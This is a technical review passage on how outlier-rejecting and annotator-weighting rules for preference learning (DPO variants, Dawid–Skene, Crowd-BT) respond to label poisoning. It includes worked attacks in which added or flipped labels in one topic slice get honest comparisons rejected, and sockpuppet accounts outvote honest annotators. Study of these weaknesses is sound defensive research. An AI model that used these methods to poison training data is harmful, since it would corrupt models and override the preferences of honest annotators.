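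Liang and colleagues prove that ROPO's alternating rounds converge. They also show that the noise-resistant part of the loss has the same optimum whether or not labels are randomly flipped, as long as fewer than half are. At this optimum, however, the model gives the majority's answer a probability of 1.

The full loss includes some ordinary DPO, which softens this. For a group of similar comparisons that the model can fit freely, with an observed share q for one answer, the optimum p satisfies

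p − q = α · (2q − 1) · p · (1 − p)

With α = 14, an honest share of 60% becomes 88%, and one of 75% becomes 97%, even before the filter removes anything. Liang and colleagues note that the DPO part could help avoid discrimination against minorities, but at this setting it preserves little of a minority's view. The sharpening also helps an attacker who has reversed a majority. In the earlier slice, where A's true share was 90% but only 20 of the 100 labels favoured it, ROPO's loss would lower A's share to about 2%.

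RW-DPO has the most relevant guarantee, because it allows a fixed fraction of comparisons to be flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the learned direction converges to the true one and the method finds the flips above a certain margin. Their proof requires the initial DPO fit to point in the right direction. The worst-case flips described earlier violate this condition by pulling DPO toward a rival direction, and RW-DPO then stays near that direction.

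Another premise is that the set of flips is fixed before annotators give their labels, which rules out an adaptive adversary.

The proof also requires preferences to keep getting more decisive as the dataset grows, so that honest annotators almost never dissent except on close calls. A rule can then safely treat strong disagreement as a flipped label. That isn't safe in the MultiPref data, where two screened experts disagreed half the time.

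The language-model runs also fall outside this theory. They discounted labels but never reversed them. With their cut of 0.85 and saturation weight of 0.005, the comparison at −3 settles at a reliability weight of 0.57.

Xu and colleagues prove that training with FA-DPO on corrupted data leads to the same policy as training on clean data if the flip predictor is right, and that the flip predictor converges quickly if the policy is right. Each of these two main theorems assumes what the other is meant to establish, so neither covers the case where both the predictor and the policy start out wrong.

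As with rDPO, the labels alone don't determine the flip rate. In the slice, A's 20% share would also fit an honest share of 90% with 87.5% of labels flipped. An attacker can also choose which labels to flip by topic, which the predictor doesn't use as a feature. Cho and colleagues offer no guarantee for PLC-DPO and leave the theory to future work.

### Random flips, clear-cut flips and flips tied to a feature

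Most experiments flip labels at random, and the rules do well in these tests. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts and counted how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the chosen ones in the dataset. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% to 35.2%, while ROPO's went from 78.8% to 79.2%. In the fifth of the data with the highest ROPO loss, 60% of the comparisons had flipped labels. The filter would also drop the other 40%, which had kept their original labels.

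Luo and colleagues' language-model tests of rDPO show more directly where the corrections go. As before, a 50% win rate means quality equal to that of DPO trained on clean labels.

| Labels flipped | RW-DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | Share of RW-DPO's correction on flipped labels | Share of PLC-DPO's correction on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.8% | 53.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 26% | 10% |
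| 20% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 43% | 20% |
| 30% | 55.1% | 54.0% | 51% | 30% |

PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, yet the model trained with it did as well as one trained with RW-DPO. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that a rule discounts the right comparisons. Some of the gain may come from training less strongly on difficult pairs in general.

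RW-DPO was more selective, but it down-weighted 11–13% of the unflipped comparisons and only about 30% of the flipped ones. With 10% of labels flipped, roughly three quarters of the comparisons it down-weighted were unflipped.

Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO targets flipped labels better. With 20% of labels flipped, the method assigned an average share of 0.47 to "flipped" for the flipped comparisons and 0.20 for the rest. But the rest were four times as numerous, so about 62% of the total assigned to "flipped" fell on comparisons that nobody had flipped.

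Rejection can make a model worse when few labels are wrong. In tests by Cho and colleagues on Nectar-60k, a fairly clean dataset, a model trained with ROPO won only 25.9% of the time against one trained with DPO. After they flipped 30% of the labels, ROPO won 69.3% of the time against DPO trained on the same flipped data. A likely cause of ROPO's poor result on the original data is its fixed filtering rate, which Liang and colleagues list as a limitation, though the extra responses it adds could also have contributed.

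Bukharin and colleagues tested a more damaging pattern on three simulated robots. In every training batch, they flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in true reward, which are the clearest comparisons. The table shows each robot's performance as a fraction of what it achieves when trained on the true reward.

| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah, standard | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, standard | Ant, R3M | Hopper, standard | Hopper, R3M |
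|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 6% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| about 12% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| about 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R3M usually did slightly better than standard training, though often by less than the variation between runs. Once a quarter of the labels were wrong, both methods nearly failed. A cap limits the influence of each flipped label, but when 25% of the labels are flipped, their combined influence can still be large.

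Flipped labels are easiest to find on clear comparisons, if the flips are few and the model is simple. Luo and colleagues simulated a linear model and flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, only on pairs with true log-odds of at least 3.5.

| Rule | Flips flagged | Honest comparisons flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% |
| Trimmed fit | 94% | 0.4% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% |
| Penalty of R3M's kind | 99% | 35% |

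Honest comparisons made up 81% of those the R3M-style penalty flagged. Ordinary trimming was at least as precise as RW-DPO here, but it can only drop a comparison, not reverse it.

The results are much worse in the earlier simulation with flips tied to an unrelated feature. DPO's learned direction was off by 0.591 radians, compared with 0.153 for a fit to the correct labels. RW-DPO was off by 0.566, trimming by 0.576, PLC-DPO by 0.577 and the R3M-style penalty by 0.580, so even RW-DPO closed only about 6% of the gap between DPO and the correct-label fit. This is probably the most worrying result for a developer who expects an adaptive attacker, because the rules helped so little even though the flips weren't chosen to defeat any particular one.

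FA-DPO's results look far better, but the test favored it. Xu and colleagues chose which pairs to flip with a randomly initialized logistic model, and FA-DPO then fitted another logistic model. They restricted the fitted model to length features, so the match wasn't perfect.

FA-DPO ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly after training on a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which GPT-4 wrote many of the preferred answers and 40% of the labels were flipped. No other method exceeded 62%. On UltraFeedback, a more varied dataset, FA-DPO reached 70.8% and no other method exceeded 54.1%. These experiments show that a developer can undo heavy corruption when the flips follow a pattern that the predictor can represent. An attacker who knows the features therefore has a strong reason to choose flips that the predictor would miss.

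### Errors or disagreement in Anthropic's dialogues

Researchers have also run these rules on real preference data without adding any flips. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues (Anthropic HH), R3M gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the comparisons, while Hölder-DPO estimated a contamination rate of about 25%.

R3M's figure counts the comparisons below a threshold that depends on λ, while Hölder-DPO's comes from the average probabilities that the trained model assigns to the labels and depends on γ. Fujisawa and colleagues tested the effect of γ on 10,000 comparisons of film reviews, 40% of which had flipped labels.

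| γ | Estimated contamination | Share of flagged comparisons that were flips | Honest comparisons flagged, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 170 of 6,000 |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 340 of 6,000 |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 940 of 6,000 |

On the same data, the estimate nearly doubled as γ rose from 2 to 8. The experimenters had also already removed pairs that differed only slightly in quality, which makes flips easier to recognize. The 25% for Anthropic HH is therefore a rough figure, even if every unlikely label is contamination.

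There is some evidence that the flagged labels are bad. Bukharin and colleagues found that Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that R3M corrected. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the comparisons that Hölder-DPO flagged, models trained on the rest had higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for every training method they tested.

But a judge model can only detect that a label differs from its own preference, so it would also flag sincere minority preferences. Removing comparisons doesn't always help, either. Bukharin and colleagues also tried a simple filter that trains a DPO model, drops the comparisons with low margins, and trains again. The filter lowered the win rate from 59.9% to 55.1% on Anthropic HH but raised it from 57.7% to 62.6% on Reddit summaries.

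Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the removed comparisons and found that the prompts were often harmful requests that a model should refuse, and that both responses gave the information anyway. An annotator choosing between two such responses may pick the less detailed one because it does less harm, or the more useful one because neither refuses. These labels look more like disagreement about an awkward choice than like mistakes. Dropping them would also remove feedback about harmful requests, the kind of feedback that largely erased a planted backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

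PLC-DPO has a separate category for pairs without a clear winner, and Cho and colleagues checked it against human disagreement in MultiPref. The method assigned an average share of 8.1% to "tie" when the annotators were unanimous, 9.0% when they were divided, and 10.0% when most of them saw a tie. These differences are statistically clear, but far too small for a developer to identify which individual comparisons people disagree about.

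## How an attacker can get honest comparisons rejected

A rule that rejects unlikely labels relies on a model to estimate how likely each label is. If corrupted comparisons have pulled that model away from what annotators prefer, the rule may keep the corrupted comparisons and reject honest ones. Statisticians have long known both errors from ordinary regression, where they call the first masking and the second swamping.

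### Masking and swamping

A common way to look for outliers is to fit a model to all the data and check which points lie far from it. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, describe two ways this can fail. In masking, the outliers pull the fit so far toward themselves that they no longer stand out. In swamping, the distorted fit is so far from some good points that they look like outliers.

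*Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates both errors on one contaminated dataset. Cases count as outliers if their distance from the fit exceeds a cutoff that only about 1% of clean cases should exceed. With an ordinary least-squares fit, several contaminated cases stayed below the cutoff and many clean ones exceeded it. With a regression method designed to resist outliers, the same kind of cutoff flagged every contaminated case and almost no clean ones.

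*Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) shows how severe swamping can get. It tests an older method that deletes one point at a time and measures how much the correlations in the data change. The method should have wrongly flagged about 5% of the good points, but it flagged nearly all of them as the contamination grew stronger, because deleting one point leaves the other contaminated points in place. Zhao and colleagues designed the simulation to produce strong swamping, so it doesn't show how often errors this large occur.

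### The argument in five steps

The case that an attacker can get honest comparisons rejected runs as follows:

1. The rule judges each comparison by a reference fit, which comes from data that the attacker has altered.
2. The attacker can move this fit.
3. After the move, honest comparisons disagree with the fit strongly enough to look like outliers.
4. The rule removes, weakens or reverses them.
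5. The next fit has less honest data behind it, so it moves further toward the attacker's labels.

The attack needs steps 1 to 4. Step 5 would make the damage worse, but honest comparisons can be lost without it.

### A slice of 100 comparisons

In a constructed example, a dataset has 10,000 honest comparisons, including a slice of 100 about one kind of prompt. In this slice, 90 labels favour answer A and 10 favour B. The model has one free parameter per slice, so its fitted probability for each answer equals that answer's share of the slice's labels. The developer fits the model to all the data, drops every label with a fitted probability below 1/3, and refits it.

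The attacker adds comparisons to the slice, all labelled B.

| Comparisons added for B | A's share in the first fit | What the rule drops | B's share after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | the 10 honest labels for B | 0% |
| 20 | 75% | all 30 labels for B, 10 of them honest | 0% |
| 60 | 56% | nothing | 44% |
| 100 | 45% | nothing | 55% |
| 200 | 30% | all 90 honest labels for A | 100% |

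With 20 added comparisons, the rule removes the attacker's labels and keeps the majority's. It also removes the labels of the ten people who sincerely preferred B, as it would have without an attack. From 35 added comparisons onward, B's share is at least 1/3, so the attacker's labels survive (masking). At 200, the rule removes every honest label for A (swamping). Without the rule, B's share would have been 70%.

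To find the tipping point, let k be the number of added comparisons. The rule drops the labels for A when

90 / (100 + k) < 1/3

which means that k must exceed 170. At exactly 170, A's share is 1/3 and its labels survive. One more comparison for B removes all 90 of them.

The rule makes the attack much more powerful past this point. With it, an attacker can raise B's share to 100% by adding 171 comparisons, whereas reaching even 99% without it would take 8,900.

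Flipping labels takes even fewer changes. If the attacker flips 57 of the labels for A, only 33 of the 100 labels still favor A, and the rule drops those 33. The flips amount to 0.57% of the dataset.

### Why a small share of the data can be a local majority

The 200 added comparisons make up about 2% of the enlarged dataset but two thirds of the slice. The other 9,900 comparisons don't affect the slice's parameter, so they can't offset the added ones. The flips that made rDPO fail were concentrated in the same way.

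For a slice with n honest comparisons, of which a share q favour A, the same calculation gives a tipping point of

k > (3q − 1) · n

At q = 0.9, the attacker needs just over 1.7 comparisons for each honest one. With 200 comparisons, the attacker can get any slice of up to 117 honest comparisons rejected, and a slice of ten takes only 18. When honest annotators are more divided, the attacker needs fewer comparisons, just over 0.8 for each honest one at q = 0.6.

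The attacker doesn't need to see the training data to find a suitable slice. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes two methods that use only a separate sample of similar data. The attacker can pick a group by known attributes, such as age or race, or run a clustering algorithm and choose a cluster that looks vulnerable. For preference data, a list of common topics might be enough.

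The attack in the example triples the size of the slice, though, so a developer who tracked the number of comparisons per topic could notice the surge. It would be harder to notice on a topic that was new or that nobody tracked.

### When the attacker can't alter the reference

The first step of the argument fails if the developer judges comparisons against something the attacker can't change. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this matters for image classifiers. They distinguished fixed filters, whose limits stay the same whatever the attacker adds, from data-dependent filters, whose limits come partly from the poisoned data.

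Their filter computes a centroid for each class, which is the average of its examples. It removes examples too far from their class's centroid, either in straight-line distance or along the line joining the two centroids. The fixed version uses the true centroids, and the data-dependent version uses the centroids of the poisoned data. The attacker knows the filter and the clean data, and can add examples but not change existing ones. The table shows results on two image datasets when the attacker adds 30% poisoned data. MNIST-1-7 consists of about 13,000 handwritten ones and sevens.

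| Dataset | Error without poison | Certified limit on the error, true centroids | Error under attack, poisoned centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 10% | 22% |

When the filter used the true centroids, no tested attack pushed the error above 4%. The best attack on MNIST-1-7 with poisoned centroids placed almost all of its examples at a single point. This shifted one centroid and rotated the line between the two centroids, so that the filter accepted examples far outside its original limits.

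This is the closest experimental evidence for the argument, and it strongly supports the claim that an attacker can subvert a filter by shifting the reference it uses to judge outliers. However, it demonstrates masking, in which bad data passes the filter, rather than swamping, in which the filter rejects good data. Steinhardt and colleagues assumed in their analysis that the filter would not discard important clean examples, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how much damage swamping would do.

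The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. With 5% poison or less, both datasets were still certifiably safe, even with poisoned centroids. That is reassuring for attacks on a whole dataset, but less so for an attack on one slice, where poison amounting to 2% of the whole dataset can make up two thirds of the slice's labels.

A fixed filter doesn't guarantee safety either. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centroids. The reviews had nearly 90,000 word features, many irrelevant to the classification, so the attacker had many ways to make poisoned data that passed the filter.

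No developer knows the true centroids or their equivalent for preference data, the true reward of every response. The down-weighting rules for preferences all take their reference from the suspect data, so the first step applies to them. A developer could avoid this by taking the reference from a small set of trusted comparisons, provided that the set covers the part of the data under attack.

### When honest data elsewhere hold the fit in place

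The example gave each slice its own parameter, which makes the attack unrealistically easy. A language model shares parameters across topics, so what it learns about long answers from questions on cooking and travel also affects its answers about gifts. Honest comparisons on other topics can therefore reduce the attacker's influence.

At the opposite extreme, a single parameter covers all 10,000 comparisons, and 90% of them favour the same kind of answer. The attacker's 200 comparisons then lower that share only to 88%, and the rule drops them. To get the honest majority rejected, the attacker would need 17,000 comparisons instead of 170.

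Real models lie in between. If the honest data elsewhere stabilize the slice's fit as much as another 100 labels would, also split 90–10 for A, the tipping point doubles to 340.

This protection depends on the other slices agreeing with the one under attack. If annotators elsewhere mostly prefer the other kind of answer, the borrowed labels might be split 10–90 instead. The fit would then start at 50% for A, and the attacker would need just over 100 comparisons. Shared parameters protect annotators who share the majority's preferences, but make it easier for an attacker to get unusual preferences rejected.

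Experiments on classifiers suggest that sharing parameters across groups often helps a good deal. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* reports tests on groups of 10 to 100 people in UCI Adult, a dataset for predicting income. The attacker added two mislabelled records to a group for every honest one. A model with a free parameter for each group would have followed the false labels every time, but the small neural network tested lost only 16 percentage points of accuracy across the ten worst-hit groups.

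Some groups fared much worse. When the attacker added as many false records as honest ones, accuracy in the worst-hit group fell by 47 points. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirmed that groups in the same dataset differ widely in susceptibility, even under stronger attacks. An attacker may therefore fail against a particular group but has a better chance when free to choose the target.

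The easiest targets seem to be groups that the model already treats as distinct. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attackers clustered the images either by their raw pixels or by a network's internal representation of them. Accuracy in the five worst-hit clusters fell by 19 points when the clusters were based on raw pixels and by 33 points when they were based on the network's deepest layer. Large language models represent topics in great detail, so they may resemble the free-parameter example more than the small income classifier did. Nobody seems to have tested this with an outlier rule on preference data.

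### When the fit doesn't move far enough

Honest labels can disagree with the fit without looking like outliers. With 100 added comparisons in the example, B has the majority, but the rule still keeps every label for A. The rule's threshold determines how many more comparisons the attacker must add to get those labels rejected.

| Rule drops labels with a probability below | Added comparisons at which B's labels survive | Added comparisons at which A's labels are lost |
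|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 35 | 171 |
| 1/5 | 13 | 351 |
| 1/10 | 0 | 801 |

With a lower threshold, an attacker must add more comparisons to make the rule reject the majority's labels, but the rule also protects less against a few false labels. At a threshold of 1/10, the rule does nothing in this slice until the attacker has added 801 comparisons.

Some of the published rules act only on strong disagreement. When A's share is 30%, an honest label for A has a margin of −0.85. With a cut of 1 and a margin spread of 1, RW-DPO would start to discount that label only after the attacker had added about 235 comparisons. Hölder-DPO leaves almost no weight at a margin of −3, but the attacker would have to add about 1,800 comparisons to push the margin that low, a much larger attack than 2% of the data.

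A filter that drops a fixed share of the data behaves differently, because it ranks labels from all slices together. Suppose that annotators in the rest of the dataset are also split 90–10. The other 9,900 comparisons then contain 990 honest dissenting labels, each with a probability of 10%. A filter that drops the least likely 2% removes only some of these and keeps the labels for A, which have a probability of 30%. A filter that drops 20%, as ROPO does, removes all 990 dissenting labels and then the 90 for A. It then removes the rest of the slice, including the attacker's labels, because at 70% they are still less likely than the typical label elsewhere.

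The attack on a fixed-share filter is therefore less predictable. But the example also shows that such a filter can discard many honest dissenters even without an attacker.

### When the damage is already done

In the fourth step, the rule weakens honest comparisons once they look like outliers. This may not matter if the developer only wants to know which answer is better. In the example, the attacker needs only 81 comparisons to take the majority and change that result, while the rule doesn't start to work against A until 171.

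The rejection still strengthens the model's preference for B. When 70% of comparisons favor B, the log-odds for B are 0.85. At 100%, they have no upper limit and keep rising until training stops. In RLHF, a small difference in reward may not overcome the penalty for moving away from the reference model, while a very large one can far outweigh it.

Rejected comparisons can also matter for something other than the question they answer. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, for example, clean safety comparisons suppressed a backdoor. Losing such comparisons is probably the most serious way rejection could add to an attack, but this is untested.

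### When errors build up, and when they don't

*Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), a survey, gives some support to the idea that each fit makes the next one worse. It warns that selection errors may accumulate when a method trains only on low-loss examples, particularly if some examples are ambiguous.

The rule in the constructed example has no gradual build-up. It either drops all the labels for an answer or keeps them all, so one round settles the matter. A softer rule can drift. Suppose the rule gives every label a weight equal to its probability under the last fit. With a labels for A and b for B, and a last fit that gave A a share p, the new odds for A are

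(a · p) / (b · (1 − p)) = (a/b) · p/(1 − p)

Each refit multiplies A's odds by a/b. After 100 added comparisons, there are 90 labels for A and 110 for B, so each refit multiplies the odds by 0.82. A's share starts at 45% and falls to about 10% after ten refits. This rule never rejects a label outright, but its tipping point is only 80 added comparisons, because repeated refits push even a narrow majority's share toward 100%.

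Whether a real method drifts like this depends on how many times it refits and on the other terms in its loss. A method that computes its weights only once can't drift. Capping the weight, as R3M does, prevents a label's influence from shrinking to zero.

The outcome also depends on whether the developer reconsiders rejected comparisons. Suppose the developer collects more honest feedback after the attacker has added 200 comparisons and the rule has dropped all labels for A. If the developer applies the rule using the last fit, in which A has a share of zero, the rule will reject every new label for A, however many there are. If the developer first refits the model to the whole dataset, 15 more labels for A are enough to bring its share back to 1/3, and the rule will then keep every label for A.

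Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize mislabelled examples, so false labels often have a higher loss early in training. This might break the cycle, and some methods use it to select data. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side and each picks low-loss examples for the other, which makes it harder for one network to reinforce its own mistakes.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) indicates where this stops working. It tested ten methods for learning from mislabelled data, including co-teaching. On images of nine kinds of tissue, it corrupted labels at rates that depended on the image.

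| Labels corrupted | Final accuracy, standard training | Final accuracy, co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 56.5% | 86.5% |
| 90% | 15.1% | 15.5% |

Co-teaching worked well at 50% corruption, but at 90%, where false labels far outnumbered correct ones, it was no better than standard training. An attacker who dominates one slice of the dataset creates similar conditions there while leaving the rest almost clean. The networks may then learn the attacker's pattern first in that slice, and honest labels would have the higher loss. Using two networks wouldn't solve this, since both learn from the same altered data.

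### Attacks that slip past the filter

Most research on defeating filters has focused on evasion, where the attacker gets poisoned data accepted. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* presents attacks of this kind. One of the filters they evade, which is similar to the rules used on preference data, trains a model on all the data and discards the examples with the highest loss. Tight clusters of poisoned examples evade this filter too, because together they influence training enough that the model fits them and their loss is low.

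To simplify the problem, the researchers assumed that the defender would discard no clean examples. They mention that a savvy attacker might get particularly useful clean examples thrown out, but they did not study this. Their high error rates therefore come from poisoned examples that the defender fails to remove, and we can learn little from them about the effect of removing honest data.

Their filters also removed a fixed 5% of each class, which limits swamping. With 10,000 clean examples, such a filter discards 500. If an attacker adds 300 poisoned examples and all of them evade the filter, it discards 515 clean ones. That is only 15 more than without the attack, although the attack may change which clean examples are discarded.

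At 3% poison, the attack hardly moved the centroids, and adjusting it to exploit the movement raised the error by only a few percentage points. The adjustment had a larger effect with 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, where the error rose by 7.5 points with it and by 1.1 without it. This study and the one by Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that an attacker needs a large share of the relevant data to move a filter's reference.

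Later work has counted the clean examples that a filter removes during an attack. *Witches' Brew* (2020) made small changes to 4% of the images in CIFAR-10 so that a model trained on them would misclassify a chosen image. When an outlier filter removed 500 images, 248 were poisoned and 252 were clean. Random removal would have taken 200 poisoned and 300 clean images.

Half of the removed images were clean, but this was fewer than chance would have removed, so the result mainly shows that the filter detected the poison poorly rather than that swamping occurred. Identifying swamping would also require running the same filter on the unpoisoned images, and such comparisons are hard to find for both classifiers and language models.

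### When losing a few comparisons changes the result

An attacker might need to get only a few honest comparisons rejected if those few are influential enough. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this for public rankings of language models in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt and vote on which of two models answered it better, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores.

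Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recomputed the scores exactly. The table shows how many human votes they had to remove to change which model came first.

| Ranking | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
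| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two votes removed from Chatbot Arena were surprising losses by one version of GPT-4 to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it rose from second place to first. Huang and colleagues had a newer language model judge the same answers, and it also rated the two votes as atypical.

An outlier rule would be designed to detect this kind of vote. Under Bradley–Terry, a label that is very unlikely under the fitted model has nearly the largest possible weight in the gradient, so removing it can change the scores more than removing a typical label. The comparisons a rule is most likely to reject are therefore often among the most influential. But a rule applied to the whole ranking would also remove surprising defeats of other models, so the combined effect could be in either direction.

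Results in other fields can be just as fragile. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) cite a trial of small business loans in which removing 15 of more than 16,500 households reversed a conclusion about profits. They explain that in linear regression, a point's influence is roughly its distance from the fit multiplied by a measure of how unusual its inputs are. An honest comparison on a rare kind of prompt can be far from the fit and also have unusual inputs.

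Removing two comparisons was enough to swap the top two models on Chatbot Arena because their scores were almost equal. A reward model would give nearly the same rewards with or without those votes, so the ranking result doesn't mean that removing them would noticeably change a trained language model. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses carefully designed questions and expert annotators, were far more stable than those based on public votes.

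In training, small deletions matter most where honest feedback is scarce or closely divided. Removing five labels for the more popular answer reverses the majority in a slice split 52–48, but a 90–10 split requires removing 81. Huang and colleagues could also see every vote and choose which ones to delete. An attacker working through an outlier rule has less control, because the rule removes every label below its threshold, including any that help the attacker.

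## Attacks on rules that weight annotators

Some rules score each annotator based on their labels, then give all of that person's labels more or less weight. Carelessness is easier to detect across hundreds of labels than in a single one, but one unfairly low score can also suppress hundreds of honest labels.

### How the scores work

The simplest way to score annotators is by the share of their labels that match the majority. Many platforms instead use test questions with known answers, but Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that these are costly and often unavailable.

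The Dawid–Skene model, a standard way to combine labels from a crowd, estimates the answers and the scores together. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) describe the version for two possible answers, 1 and 0, in *Attack under Disguise*. Each annotator has an accuracy α on questions whose true answer is 1, and an accuracy β on questions whose true answer is 0. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Use the accuracies to calculate ω, the probability that a question's true answer is 1. Each annotator who answered 1 multiplies the odds by α/(1 − β), and each who answered 0 multiplies them by (1 − α)/β.
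2. Use these probabilities to update the accuracies. With x for the annotator's answer and sums over the questions they answered, α = Σωx / Σω. The formula for β has 1 − ω and 1 − x instead.

Dawid–Skene needs several labels per question, whereas preference datasets often have one. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, can score people who never labelled the same pair, because it measures them all against one set of rewards:

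P(annotator prefers A to B) = η·σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η)·σ(r_B − r_A)

The score η works like the reliability w in RW-DPO and FA-DPO, except that it applies to all of an annotator's labels. The labels count fully when η is 1, have no effect when it is one half, and count in reverse when it is below one half.

### How two accounts can outvote three people

In a constructed example, three honest annotators and an attacker with two accounts label the same 20 pairs. In each pair, A is the answer that most honest annotators prefer, and B is the other. Each honest annotator chooses B on four pairs, and the other two choose A on those pairs.

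The attacker wants B to win on two pairs where all three honest annotators chose A. On the other 18 pairs, both of the attacker's accounts copy the honest majority. For simplicity, each account has a single accuracy, and A and B start with equal odds.

The method starts from a majority vote, which picks A on every pair. On the target pairs, A wins by three votes to two. The attacker's accounts match the majority on 18 of the 20 pairs and score 0.90, while the honest annotators match it on 16 and score 0.80.

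The method then recalculates the answers. An account with a score of 0.90 multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and one with a score of 0.80 multiplies them by 4. On the target pairs, the odds for B are

9² / 4³ = 81/64 ≈ 1.27

B is now ahead, and each further round strengthens its lead.

| Round | Score of the attacker's accounts | Score of the honest annotators | Probability of B on the target pairs |
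|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.71 | over 99% |

A plain majority vote would have kept A. The attacker won because of the weighting, which was supposed to protect the honest annotators.

The attack still works if the attacker targets six of the 20 pairs, but it takes longer. B's probability starts at 8% and passes 50% in the seventh round. The honest annotators' scores then fall toward 0.50, where their labels no longer count on any pair.

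Dawid–Skene is vulnerable to an adversary who controls several accounts because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If two of those accounts always agree, it still treats them as two separate confirmations.

Two of five accounts is a large share, but an attacker with a longer record needs fewer. An account that matched the majority on 99 of 100 pairs would multiply the odds by 99, more than the three honest annotators' combined factor of 64. It could therefore overrule all three on the one pair where it disagreed, unless the software limits extreme scores.

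### Attacks on crowdsourcing systems

Miao and colleagues based an attack on this principle. Their attacker knows the aggregation method and every normal annotator's labels, and chooses false labels to change as many answers as possible while keeping the malicious accounts' accuracies high. The malicious accounts therefore agree with the normal annotators where they can't change the answer.

One of their datasets has about eight labels for each of 2,134 photographs, marking whether the person's smile is genuine. With 27% malicious annotators, the attack changed nearly half of the answers. Two malicious annotators who each supplied 250 labels changed over 10%, alongside 64 normal annotators. Accounts that always contradicted the estimated answer had little effect, because Dawid–Skene gave them very low scores. On a dataset of tweets with 20 labels each, even the disguised attack changed no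 more than about 2% of the answers.

Some of those changes may have corrected wrong answers. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* and measure accuracy against the true answers instead. They compare eight aggregation methods on the same tweets and on questions about whether two descriptions refer to the same product.

When malicious annotators always lied, Dawid–Skene was among the most resistant methods. It did much worse when they lied only on a targeted 10% or 20% of the questions. Dawid–Skene and a related method then had the lowest accuracy on the targeted questions. Overall accuracy still rose as more attackers joined, because they answered the other questions correctly, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have thought the data were improving.

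Attackers were less successful when they spread their lies over many more targets, because this made them easier to detect. More labels per question also helped the defender.

These attackers couldn't choose which questions they received. Chen, Yang and colleagues drop this restriction in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* and let malicious annotators pick questions on which normal annotators are divided. A few false labels can change the aggregated answer to such a question, and they hardly stand out. The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation method and can plan against a substitute, and Dawid–Skene worked well as one. Users who rate a chatbot's answers can also choose their questions, because they write the prompts.

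### Which results carry over to comparisons

Some of this research concerns numerical answers. Truth-discovery methods typically estimate each answer as a weighted average and give more weight to people whose past answers were close to the estimates. In CRH, one such method, an annotator's weight is

log( total squared distance of all annotators / own squared distance )

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked CRH on 700 texts that people had rated for emotion from −100 to 100. With 10% malicious annotators, the average squared change in the targeted ratings was 93.69, a typical shift of just under 10 points on the 200-point scale. In a test where 20% of annotators were malicious, the malicious annotators ended up with higher weights than the normal ones, partly because they gave up on targets they had little chance of moving.

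These attackers' method of gaining weight also works with comparisons, but the size of the effect on ratings doesn't apply there, because a rater can shift a score by a few points and stay within the range of honest opinion, whereas a comparison label has only two values.

The studies with two possible answers are closer to preference learning, but their questions had correct answers and between three and 20 labels each. When each comparison has only one label, there is no majority to match, so an attacker has to match the fitted rewards instead. This is probably easy on clear-cut pairs, where almost everyone prefers the same response.

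Shejole and colleagues tested Crowd-BT and similar models on real comparisons in which about 4,100 annotators judged which of two faces was older. The researchers added spammers until they made up 44% of the total. Some spammers answered at random, some always chose the same side, and some inverted the correct answer. Models with annotator scores kept most of their accuracy, while plain Bradley–Terry lost much of it.

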